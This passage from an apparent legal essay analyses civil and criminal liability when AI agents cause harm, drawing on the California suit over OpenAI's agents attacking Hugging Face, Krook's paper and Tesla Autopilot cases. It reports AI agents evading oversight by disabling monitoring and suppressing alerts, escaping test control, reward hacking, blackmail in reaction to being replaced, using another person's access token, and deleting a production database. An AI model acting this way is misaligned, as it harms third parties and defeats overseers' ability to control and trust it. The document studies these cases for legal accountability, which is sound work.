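On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The first of its two main claims is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a considerable number of people, such as a polluted river. The state argues that careless testing endangers everybody whose computers are on the internet.

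The second claim is deception, under a statute that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face, so the court may never have to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was a proximate cause of Hugging Face's losses.

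Foreseeability is still central to the complaint, which describes talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" for reasons specific to OpenAI. It alleges that the company knew its models behave unpredictably and sometimes take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for testing, used a flawed test environment, and either missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court.

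The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by supplying little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the accusation is true, the people best placed to tell users how agents misbehave have withheld information even from the regulator.

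OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the behaviour. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes his complaint that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability, because developers can foresee a problem they have already identified. OpenAI also cannot defend its precautions just by showing that its competitors took no better ones. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

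A victory for California might still have little bearing on ordinary users, because few of the reasons for calling the attack foreseeable to OpenAI apply to Dana. OpenAI was both the maker and the user of these agents. It had designed them, removed their safeguards, told them to practise hacking and employed people to watch them. Dana did none of this, and she could not even have bought the main model involved, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

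The evidence may matter more to her than the judgment. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) notes that some of OpenAI's agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Boone reports that the state alleges agents doing internal work at OpenAI, outside any test, could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A trial would reveal more such facts, and people who delegate ordinary work to agents would then have less excuse for not knowing them.

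### How often it happens

Harm can be foreseeable and still be too unlikely to require a precaution. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and struck a woman standing in the road. Players had hit balls out of the ground perhaps six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee that it would happen again. The House of Lords held that the club had not been careless, because the chance of hitting anybody was so small. To apply the same reasoning to Dana, a court would need some idea of how often agents do serious damage that nobody asked for.

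News reports cannot supply that. They show that something can happen, but journalists do not write about the invoices that agents collect without incident, and companies have reasons to keep their own accidents quiet. OpenAI's 80 losses of control are also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests it ran. AI News reports that OpenAI monitors tens of millions of interactions with its internal coding agents and flags those that depart from what the user intended, but does not say how many it flags. Dividing 80 by tens of millions would give a reassuringly low but meaningless rate, because the two figures describe different activities.

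Published tests report how often agents act in ways nobody asked for, and the rates vary enormously with the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated to get a better score in 0.7 per cent of 1,087 attempts at one set of tasks, most of them in software, and in 30.4 per cent of 128 attempts at a set of AI research problems. On the research problems, the model could often see how METR would score its work. A user who knew only one of these rates would be badly wrong about the other kind of task. Both rates also measure cheating on a score, which is very different from damaging a stranger's property.

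In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The two worst models tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, although nobody had suggested it. This shows that a model with an email account may threaten somebody without being told to. It does not show how often Dana's model will do so, because the researchers designed the situation to make blackmail tempting and to leave few alternatives.

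Both tests examined one agent at a time, and agents may behave differently in groups. At OpenAI, agents that were meant to work separately coordinated an attack. A firm that tests a single agent, finds it honest and then sets 50 of them to work together has not tested how they behave as a group.

Dana might prefer to rely on her own experience. Suppose her agent has chased 200 invoices in a year without doing any damage. With 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only a chance of damage above about 1.5 per cent per invoice. A reliable $50 review of the agent's plan is worth its cost at any chance above 1 in 1,600, so at 1.5 per cent it would be well worth buying. To show with the same confidence that the chance was no higher than 1 in 1,600, she would need about 4,800 invoices in a row without damage, or 24 years of them. A clean year might still impress a jury, since most people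 would find it reassuring.

### Whether a warning reaches the user

A developer may publish a specific warning that hardly any user reads. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and faults. The card describes a case during internal use in which the model needed to log in to a service. It found and used somebody else's access token instead of asking its user to log in. Less than three months later, an agent running on the same model used a stray token at PocketOS.

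Anthropic could foresee this sort of act from then on. Cursor, which built its product on the model, should have read the system card. PocketOS is a harder case because it was a small software firm that had bought one company's coding tool, which ran another company's model. A business that lets an agent work near its live systems arguably ought to find out what the model's maker says about the model, but system cards can run to hundreds of pages, and Crane would have had to know that the relevant paragraph was there. A consumer who asks an agent to sort holiday photographs may not know which model it runs on, and a court is unlikely to expect her to look up its system card.

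Crane's post about PocketOS had more than 6.8 million views within a week, according to Leib, whose report for ABC News also reached people who do not follow technology. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on it, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), so a business looking for examples could find this one in a few minutes. Even so, most users have never heard of PocketOS. It may be common knowledge among programmers by now that agents sometimes delete things, but probably not yet among people who use an agent to book restaurants.

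Dana is somewhere between the programmer and the diner. She uses an agent for business, with other people's interests at stake, so a court would expect her to have made some enquiries, but not to know what is in a system card. Her customer does not need to show that she knew. Misuse of a password was foreseeable even in January 2026, because people in business knew long before agents existed not to leave old passwords where a new assistant could find them, and the product's main selling point was that it would work out its own way of getting the money. The incidents since then have made it harder for her to say that she thought the software would ask first.

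If she had kept the passwords elsewhere and the agent had got into the cold store by exploiting a flaw in the building's software, whether she could have foreseen the break-in would depend much more on the date. Before July 2026, a wholesaler would have had little reason to think a program for handling paperwork might break into anything. After the news about Hugging Face, she might have wondered whether hers could, but the agents in that story were experimental models that OpenAI had told to hack. A jury could reasonably decide that she was entitled to think her product was different, at least until somebody reported an ordinary product doing the same.

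## Whether a user can be guilty of a crime the agent chose

A criminal court gives less weight to what a reasonable wholesaler would have expected, because most serious offences depend on what the defendant herself wanted or knew. If two users give the same product the same instruction and their agents do identical damage, one user may be guilty of a crime and the other not.

The Model Penal Code distinguishes four guilty states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. English law has rough equivalents. A fifth possibility is that the user could not have known what would happen. Suppose the agent does the same thing to the cold store in every case, and only Dana's state of mind when she typed the instruction differs.

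### Five versions of Dana

If Dana hoped the agent would damage the customer's property until he paid, she acted purposely. In England she could be charged with criminal damage, which carries up to ten years in prison. Under the Model Penal Code, purposely causing more than $5,000 of such damage is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years. The Computer Misuse Act could also apply if she intended to get access she knew was unauthorised. She need not have had a particular computer in mind, so she could be guilty even if the agent chose the target. Causation is a weak defence here because the rule that protected the heroin supplier in *Kennedy* applies only when another person, rather than an AI agent, made the decision.

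Hoping that a harm will happen is not enough to make someone guilty of it. A man who buys his rich uncle a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash, is not a murderer if it does, because he did nothing to make the flight dangerous. Dana did make the errand more dangerous, by leaving passwords within the agent's reach. But her instruction looked innocent, so a prosecutor would need a message or a remark that revealed what she hoped for.

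Suppose Dana didn't want a break-in but thought it likely. Under the Code, a person knows that a result will follow only if she is practically certain of it. English law is similar. After *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, a jury may infer intention from foresight only if the result was virtually certain and the defendant realised that. If Dana put the chance at 60 per cent, she was therefore only reckless. Knowledge of an existing fact is easier to prove, because the Code treats someone as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. A user who sees her agent logging in to an account, strongly suspects that it isn't hers and decides not to check may count as knowing that it isn't.

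Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the jury had considered what an adult would have realised rather than what the boys realised.

In England, reckless damage is the same offence as intentional damage and carries the same maximum sentence. Under the Code as drafted, reckless damage is a petty misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of 30 days, however large the loss. The federal and English computer offences mostly do not apply, because they require intentional access or knowledge that the act is unauthorised.

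The risk Dana was aware of must also be one the offence covers. If she had read about PocketOS, she knew that agents can delete data. But the Criminal Damage Act counts a change to a computer's contents as damage only if it physically harms the machine, so a prosecutor would have to prove she realised that the agent might damage something tangible.

In the original story, Dana should have known about the danger but never thought of it. The Code punishes negligent damage to property only when somebody uses fire, explosives or a similarly destructive force, and English law has no general offence of negligent damage. But suppose the debtor had been a care home, and a resident had died of cold after the agent switched off the heating. In England, Dana could be charged with gross negligence manslaughter if there had been a serious and obvious risk of death.

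*R v Rose* (2017) would help a user who never opened her agent's log. An optometrist failed to examine images of a boy's eyes that would have revealed a dangerous condition, and he died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death would not have been obvious to somebody who knew only what she knew, even though she would have known more if she had examined the images. On this reasoning, a criminal court would not judge the user by what the log contained. A civil court might, since reasonable care can include checking.

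A user who could not have known of any danger can be guilty only of strict-liability offences, mostly regulatory ones such as pollution. Her state of mind is irrelevant to these offences, so she has to argue that she did not cause the harm. In *R v Hughes* (2013), a driver affected by heroin swerved into an uninsured motorist's vehicle and died. The UK Supreme Court held that the uninsured motorist had not caused the death, because there was nothing wrong with his driving. A careful user whose agent polluted a river could cite that decision, although the House of Lords took a much broader view of causing pollution in *Empress*.

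### A result "too remote or accidental"

Causation also matters when a user wants one harm and the agent produces another. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, which a minority of states follow, begins with the but-for test. If the offence requires purpose or knowledge, the defendant must also have wanted or contemplated the result.

The user is still liable if the harm differs from what she planned only because it fell on another person or other property, or because it was less serious. She is also liable if the result was the same kind of harm she planned and was not "too remote or accidental in its occurrence" to have a just bearing on her guilt. For crimes of recklessness or negligence, a court makes the same comparison between the result and the risk she ignored or should have noticed. For strict-liability crimes, the result must be a probable consequence of what she did.

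Suppose Dana told the agent to ruin the customer's fish, but it switched off a cold store full of cheese. She is guilty, because only the property differs from what she intended. If she told it to ruin his stock by any method and it found the building controls, the harm is of the kind she wanted, and it is hardly accidental, because the agent was looking for a way to cause it. But if a repairman called out because of the shutdown crashed his van on the way, his injuries are too remote. The case is hardest if she wanted the customer's website offline for a weekend and the agent thawed his stock instead, because a jury would have to decide whether lost sales and spoiled goods are the same kind of harm.

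The drafters put "just" in brackets so that each legislature could keep it or leave it out. Either way, the test requires a moral judgment that causal analysis cannot replace.

The section has no separate rule for intervening acts, so an agent's choice matters only if it makes the result remote or accidental. New Jersey's version also excludes some results "dependent on another's volitional act". "Another" almost certainly means another person, though a lawyer there might describe the login in those words.

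### Helpers who get more than they asked for

Under an older rule in many American states, a person who helps with one crime is also guilty of any further crime that was its natural and probable consequence, even if he did not want or expect it.

The facts of *People v. Luparello* (1986) closely resemble a user giving an AI agent a vague instruction. Luparello wanted to find a woman who had left him, and told friends to get the information from an acquaintance of hers "at any cost". They later shot the acquaintance dead while Luparello was elsewhere. A California appeal court upheld his murder conviction because he had encouraged an assault, and a killing was a natural and probable consequence of it. The Model Penal Code rejects this rule, and California abolished it for murder from 2019, because it can convict someone of murder who was only careless about what his friends would do.

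England had a milder rule, which required the helper to have at least foreseen the further crime as a possibility. In *R v Jogee* (2016), Jogee had shouted encouragement to a friend, who then stabbed another man to death. The Supreme Court held that the law had been wrong since the Privy Council decided *Chan Wing-siu* in 1984. A helper must intend to assist the further crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. The court set aside Jogee's murder conviction, and a second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

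Dana would not be guilty under the American rule either, because she wasn't helping with any crime. The rule might matter if she had told the agent to read the customer's private email and the agent had gone on to thaw his stock. Even then, a court would have to extend the rule from human accomplices to software. In England a prosecutor wouldn't need the rule, since recklessness is enough for criminal damage.

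### A worm and a shopping bot

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the internet to show how weak its security was. The worm entered computers through software flaws and guessed passwords. Morris wanted it to spread unnoticed, so it checked whether each machine already had a copy. An administrator could keep the worm out by faking a "yes", so Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the check would happen, and copies piled up, crashing machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

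At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $1,000 as a result. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York disagreed and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss as a result is still a crime, usually a misdemeanour.

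Morris had not picked the individual machines and was wrong about what his program would do to them, but neither point helped him because he had built it to enter other people's computers. A user who tells an agent to get into a debtor's systems and find out whether the debtor can pay is in the same position if the agent then damages something. Dana is in a different position because she did not intend any unauthorised access.

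In 2014 the Swiss art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a bot called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on a darknet market, a hidden website where many of the goods are illegal. The bot picked items at random and had them posted to a gallery in St Gallen, which displayed them. Its purchases included trainers, cigarettes, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills. In January 2015 the police seized the exhibits. Three months later they returned everything except the pills, which they destroyed. The prosecutor charged nobody, reasoning that the exhibition had raised questions of public interest.

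No court ruled on the case, so it is not a precedent, and it was dropped for a reason that concerned art, not automation. The artists accepted responsibility for what the bot bought. They did not know it would choose ecstasy, but they had sent it to a market full of drugs. Under Article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a person acts intentionally if he considers a result possible and accepts it. An English or American court would usually call that recklessness, so the same conduct can count as intentional in one country but not in another. Once the pills had arrived and the artists knew what they were, the bot's random choice no longer mattered to a charge of possession.

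The Swiss definition applies to Dana only if she thought of a break-in and accepted it. Asking an agent to collect an invoice is also very different from sending a bot to shop where much of the stock is illegal.

### Hallevy's three models

In 2010 the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy set out three models of criminal liability for AI. Under the first, perpetration through another, the program is an innocent agent and the programmer or user who exploited it is guilty. This model covers a user who wants the crime committed, but it only applies an old rule, under which a poisoner is guilty even if an unsuspecting servant delivers the poison. Hallevy accepted that the model does not suit a program that decides on its own to commit an offence.

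Hallevy's second model is based on natural and probable consequences. In his example, an autopilot is programmed to protect a flight's mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back in a storm, the program treats him as a threat and kills him by ejecting him or cutting off his air. If the programmers should have expected this, they may be guilty of an offence of negligence, provided one exists. If a programmer or user had set out to commit some other crime, Hallevy would hold him liable for the killing as though he had committed it knowingly.

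The part about negligence would not extend liability, because it depends on offences that already exist, and none of them fits Dana's case. The part about other crimes would extend it, but only for people who were already planning a crime, and it relies on the kind of reasoning that the English judges rejected in *Jogee*.

The third model would convict the program itself if it performed the forbidden act with functions equivalent to the knowledge or intention the offence requires. A court could then delete it or take it offline temporarily. The Antwerp researcher Joshua Krook objects in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a user could open a new chat after a court punished one instance, while punishing the whole model would affect everyone else who uses it. Convicting Dana's agent wouldn't decide whether Dana was guilty either. Hallevy didn't mean this model to excuse people, since he thought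 the models could apply together.

### Agents that hire people

Krook's central example is a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent designs an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through an online labour platform to register a company and organise meetings. The user comes back weeks later and is shocked. Krook thinks nobody may be guilty, because the agent is not a person, the user and the developer did not intend a crime, and the people the agent hired may not have known about any crime.

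He works through five scenarios with four parties in each. By his count, the party is clearly liable in one of the 20 outcomes, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected in ten, and the party is not liable in nine. Those nine are less alarming than they sound, because five of them concern the agent itself, which nobody would expect a court to convict. The lack of criminal liability for a user who never suspected a crime is also not obviously a gap, since the criminal law usually leaves accidents to the civil courts.

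The paper is more original when it discusses the people the agent hires. A site called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise errands. One advertisement was for somebody to meet a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook points out that an agent could divide a terrorist attack into similar errands, hiring one person to buy fertiliser and another to rent storage. Someone who knows only about his own lawful errand is innocent. In England, he is guilty as a helper only if he knows the essential facts of the crime, although deliberately not asking may count against him.

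Suppose Dana's agent had paid a handyman to pull the cold store's main switch. If the agent told him that the owner wanted the power off, he is innocent. A court would normally look next to the person who deceived him, but software deceived him, and Dana has no guilty mind either. If he guessed the truth and pulled the switch anyway, he is guilty of criminal damage. Because his decision was informed, Dana would probably not be guilty of causing the damage, even if she had been reckless. She could be guilty as his accessory only if she had intended to assist or encourage him.

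Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu* to argue that a user who asks for one crime and gets a more serious one is liable for the second if they foresaw it as possible. That has not been English law since *Jogee*. The user also cannot be the agent's accessory if the agent cannot commit an offence, because there is then no offence to aid. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor carelessly signalled his driver to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. The driver had not driven carelessly, so there was no offence for the conductor to have aided. A Florida proposal has the same problem. According to Forkast, the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, wants to apply an existing statute on aiders and abettors to the developers and deployers of autonomous systems.

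One of the paper's proposed reforms would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so Dana would be liable once everybody knew that agents misuse passwords. But a rule that depends on what everybody knows is closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests, and it would give a careless wholesaler a criminal record for an accident the customer can already sue over. Another reform, a new offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards, would mostly catch people who already have criminal plans, along with some researchers, as Krook concedes.

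His proposal for companies is more useful. Australian judges have inferred a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices, so they don't need to find one director who knew everything. This could allow a company to be held responsible when thousands of employees each know a little about a dangerous product. The proposal would not affect an individual user.

### Why the 2026 intrusions may not have been federal crimes

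Nobody had filed criminal charges over the 2026 intrusions by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If one employee had deliberately done the same, a prosecution would have been likely. The general view is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic broke the CFAA, because the statute requires intentional access and no human decided to break in (Techdirt, *Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

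OpenAI told its agents to hack, but it meant them to attack targets inside a test, whereas Morris meant his worm to enter strangers' computers. Anthropic was even further from intending a real attack. Some of its prompts told the models that everything around them was a simulation, which was untrue because of a configuration error. Even if the agents' access counts as the company's under *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the crime still requires somebody to have intended that access.

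The evidence of recklessness is better. Tech Policy Press (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley called the test reckless in a letter to the company's chief executive. But under the CFAA, recklessness applies only to the damage that follows intentional access, and a company that consciously risks its agents entering someone else's system has not intended them to enter it. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against staff who learned that agents were inside another company's computers and let the agents keep running. OpenAI says it learned of the access from Hugging Face.

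The decision to prosecute also depends on factors outside the statute. According to Techdirt, the lack of serious damage helps the companies. It quotes a suggestion that prosecutors might be more eager if the attacks had hit critical infrastructure or come from a Chinese developer. Baker McKenzie reports that a presidential order in June 2026 directed the Justice Department to prioritize bad actors who use agents for nefarious purposes. That description covers users who intend a crime but not careless ones.

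*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to rely on the CFAA, the FTC's powers or a new statute. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that existing law might leave nobody liable for some acts by agents that would be criminal if a person committed them. Weil is right about hacking when nobody intended the access, but his claim is too broad for physical damage in England, where recklessness is enough for guilt.

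### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to close this gap by amending the CFAA. According to the most detailed press account of the mental states their bill requires, the Chinese-language *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

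The bill's wording for operators is odd, because software is not reckless in the legal sense. It could require the operator to know that damage will follow, or only to run the agent knowingly and be reckless about the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) supports the second reading, since Hawley described the bill as making users liable for reckless deployment. Requiring knowledge of the damage would add little to existing law, but a recklessness standard would make users guilty of a crime if they foresaw the risk of a break-in and ran the agent anyway.

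Developers would face a stricter standard than users, because "should have known" describes negligence. Hawley spoke of reckless design, which would be harder to prove. Under a negligence standard, nearly every developer of a capable agent should know that it can hack, so a criminal trial would depend mainly on whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Jurors in civil cases often decide such questions, but this is an uncomfortable basis for imprisoning anybody, and 葉 reports Murphy's view that executives could go to prison. Supporters could answer that executives who expect only a fine may treat it as a business expense.

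Most of the political opposition is to regulation in general. Roll Call reports that several Republicans at Hawley's hearing on 30 September worried about falling behind China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. Paul Ohm, who testified there, saw a place for criminal law but also recommended consumer-protection and tort law. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected with such attacks. A right to sue would help somebody in the customer's position more than a conviction would.

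The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham describes it as already introduced, while LaCasse wrote a day later of plans to introduce it. Either way, it is still a proposal, and its sponsors will have to start again if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

Even if the bill were law, Dana would probably not be guilty on the original facts, because she never thought about a break-in. If she had read about an earlier break-in in the log and given the agent the next invoice anyway, she would be guilty, under the recklessness reading, of a federal hacking offence that the present CFAA does not cover. The agent's developer could be guilty even if it had read nothing about a break-in, provided it should have known what the agent could do with a stray password and had taken no reasonable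 steps to prevent it.

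## How responsibility is divided between a human supervisor and a maker

A civil court can divide a loss, whereas a criminal court has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty. An injury may have several proximate causes, so if Dana was careless with her passwords and the developer carelessly sold an agent with a dangerous habit, a jury can hold both of them liable and give each a percentage of the fault. Lawyers call this comparative fault. American jurors are supposed to consider how careless each party was, including whether it knew of the risk, and how closely that carelessness was connected with the harm. English judges look for a division that is "just and equitable", in the words of the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, and neither country has a formula for calculating the shares.

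No court seems to have divided fault between the user and the maker of an AI agent. Courts have more experience with partly self-driving cars, where a person supervises software that someone else designed.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in the dark near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers the car and adjusts its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

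According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm about them or brake. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

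Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, alleging three main design defects. First, Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although the owner's manual said its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. Second, the system for keeping drivers attentive was too weak. It had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, and he had often pulled over, shifted into park and restarted Autopilot. Third, the car did not brake for hazards outside its lane.

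Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had rejected McGee's admission of fault as a reason to dismiss the design claim. There was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and if it did, driver complacency was one of the design's dangers. This is close to the hazard test for superseding causes, except that here the human lapse came after the software.

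The claimants' weakest point was factual causation. One of their experts conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Bloom left the question to the jury, because the claimants only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports that the jurors valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are not divided by share of fault.

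McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the claimants (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Florida juries can assign fault to someone who is not on trial, so defendants there have good reason to blame that person.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature without adding several more. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, who wants to treat AI developers as criminal accomplices, also sided with Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, he asked the judges to overturn the verdict or at least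 cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The Chamber's argument is strongest on braking. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. The argument is weaker on where drivers could use Autopilot, because the claimants had evidence that Cadillac already restricted its own system to suitable roads. Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all the features the claimants wanted. Even if that is true, it does not excuse Tesla for leaving out a restriction that another manufacturer had included.

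For developers of AI agents, the most worrying evidence is probably the 23 lockouts. Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse but had not retrained him or significantly restricted him. An AI developer may have similar records of users who approve every request within a second, and a jury could ask why the developer let them continue.

### Rafaela Vasquez and Kevin Aziz Riad

Prosecutors have treated drivers more harshly than companies. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

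Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Newsday (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only."

Uber had made that job harder. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her as a pedestrian or predict that she would move into the car's path. Uber had also switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on Vasquez instead. Her lawyer complained that the company had sent her out without a second employee. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause, but listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing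 factors. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death and stopped testing in Arizona.

Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on 29 December 2019 when the car left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 miles an hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. According to Krisher and Dazio (2022), Aziz Riad appeared to be the first person using a partly automated driving system to face a felony charge in the United States over a fatal crash.

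After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed and killed two people, prosecutors charged only the driver, but both families sued Tesla as well as him. The driver could have gone to prison for more than seven years. Instead he pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation, with 90 days of house arrest, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. In December 2023 a judge ordered him to pay the families about $23,000. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) notes that Tesla recalled more than two million cars the same day to fix the system that is supposed to keep drivers attentive. The families' lawsuits were continuing at the end of 2023.

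### Whether the nearest human takes the blame

Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human to an automated system, who is blamed when it fails despite having had little control. The phrase refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming this person protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argued that people focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had changed their job. The pilots had less practice at flying by hand, yet had to deal with a sudden emergency.

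Vasquez's case fits this account best. She is the only person convicted over Herzberg's death, although Uber had made the crash more likely by removing other safeguards. But her control was not small in the ordinary sense, since she had a brake pedal and several seconds to use it. Elish's supporters would say that hardly anybody can keep watching a road for hours while a car drives itself. That is a good reason to blame Uber for depending on one bored employee, but it excuses Vasquez less if she was watching television than if she was simply too slow to react.

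Aziz Riad's case supports Elish's argument less. Nobody had employed him to test the car, and he could have slowed down at any time. Still, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), says one can argue that engineers should know people will come to trust these systems too much. Aziz Riad did not contest the charges, so no criminal trial examined how far Tesla's design had contributed to the crash.

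*Benavides* goes against her account. The driver accepted responsibility from the first emergency call, but the jury still assigned Tesla a third of the blame for the crash and ordered it to pay more than $242 million. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury in that case had no trouble clearing Tesla. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a bystander, who could not have been expected to know or accept the system's limits.

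Three crashes can't establish a tendency, but they suggest that the danger Elish describes is greater in criminal courts than in civil ones. A prosecutor can prove fairly easily that a driver was looking at a phone, whereas the decision to switch off emergency braking may involve dozens of people, none of whom was reckless. A criminal court also can't find a driver 67 per cent guilty, so a judge can take the company's part into account only in sentencing, which may help explain why neither driver went to prison.

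### A supervisor who is meant to be absent

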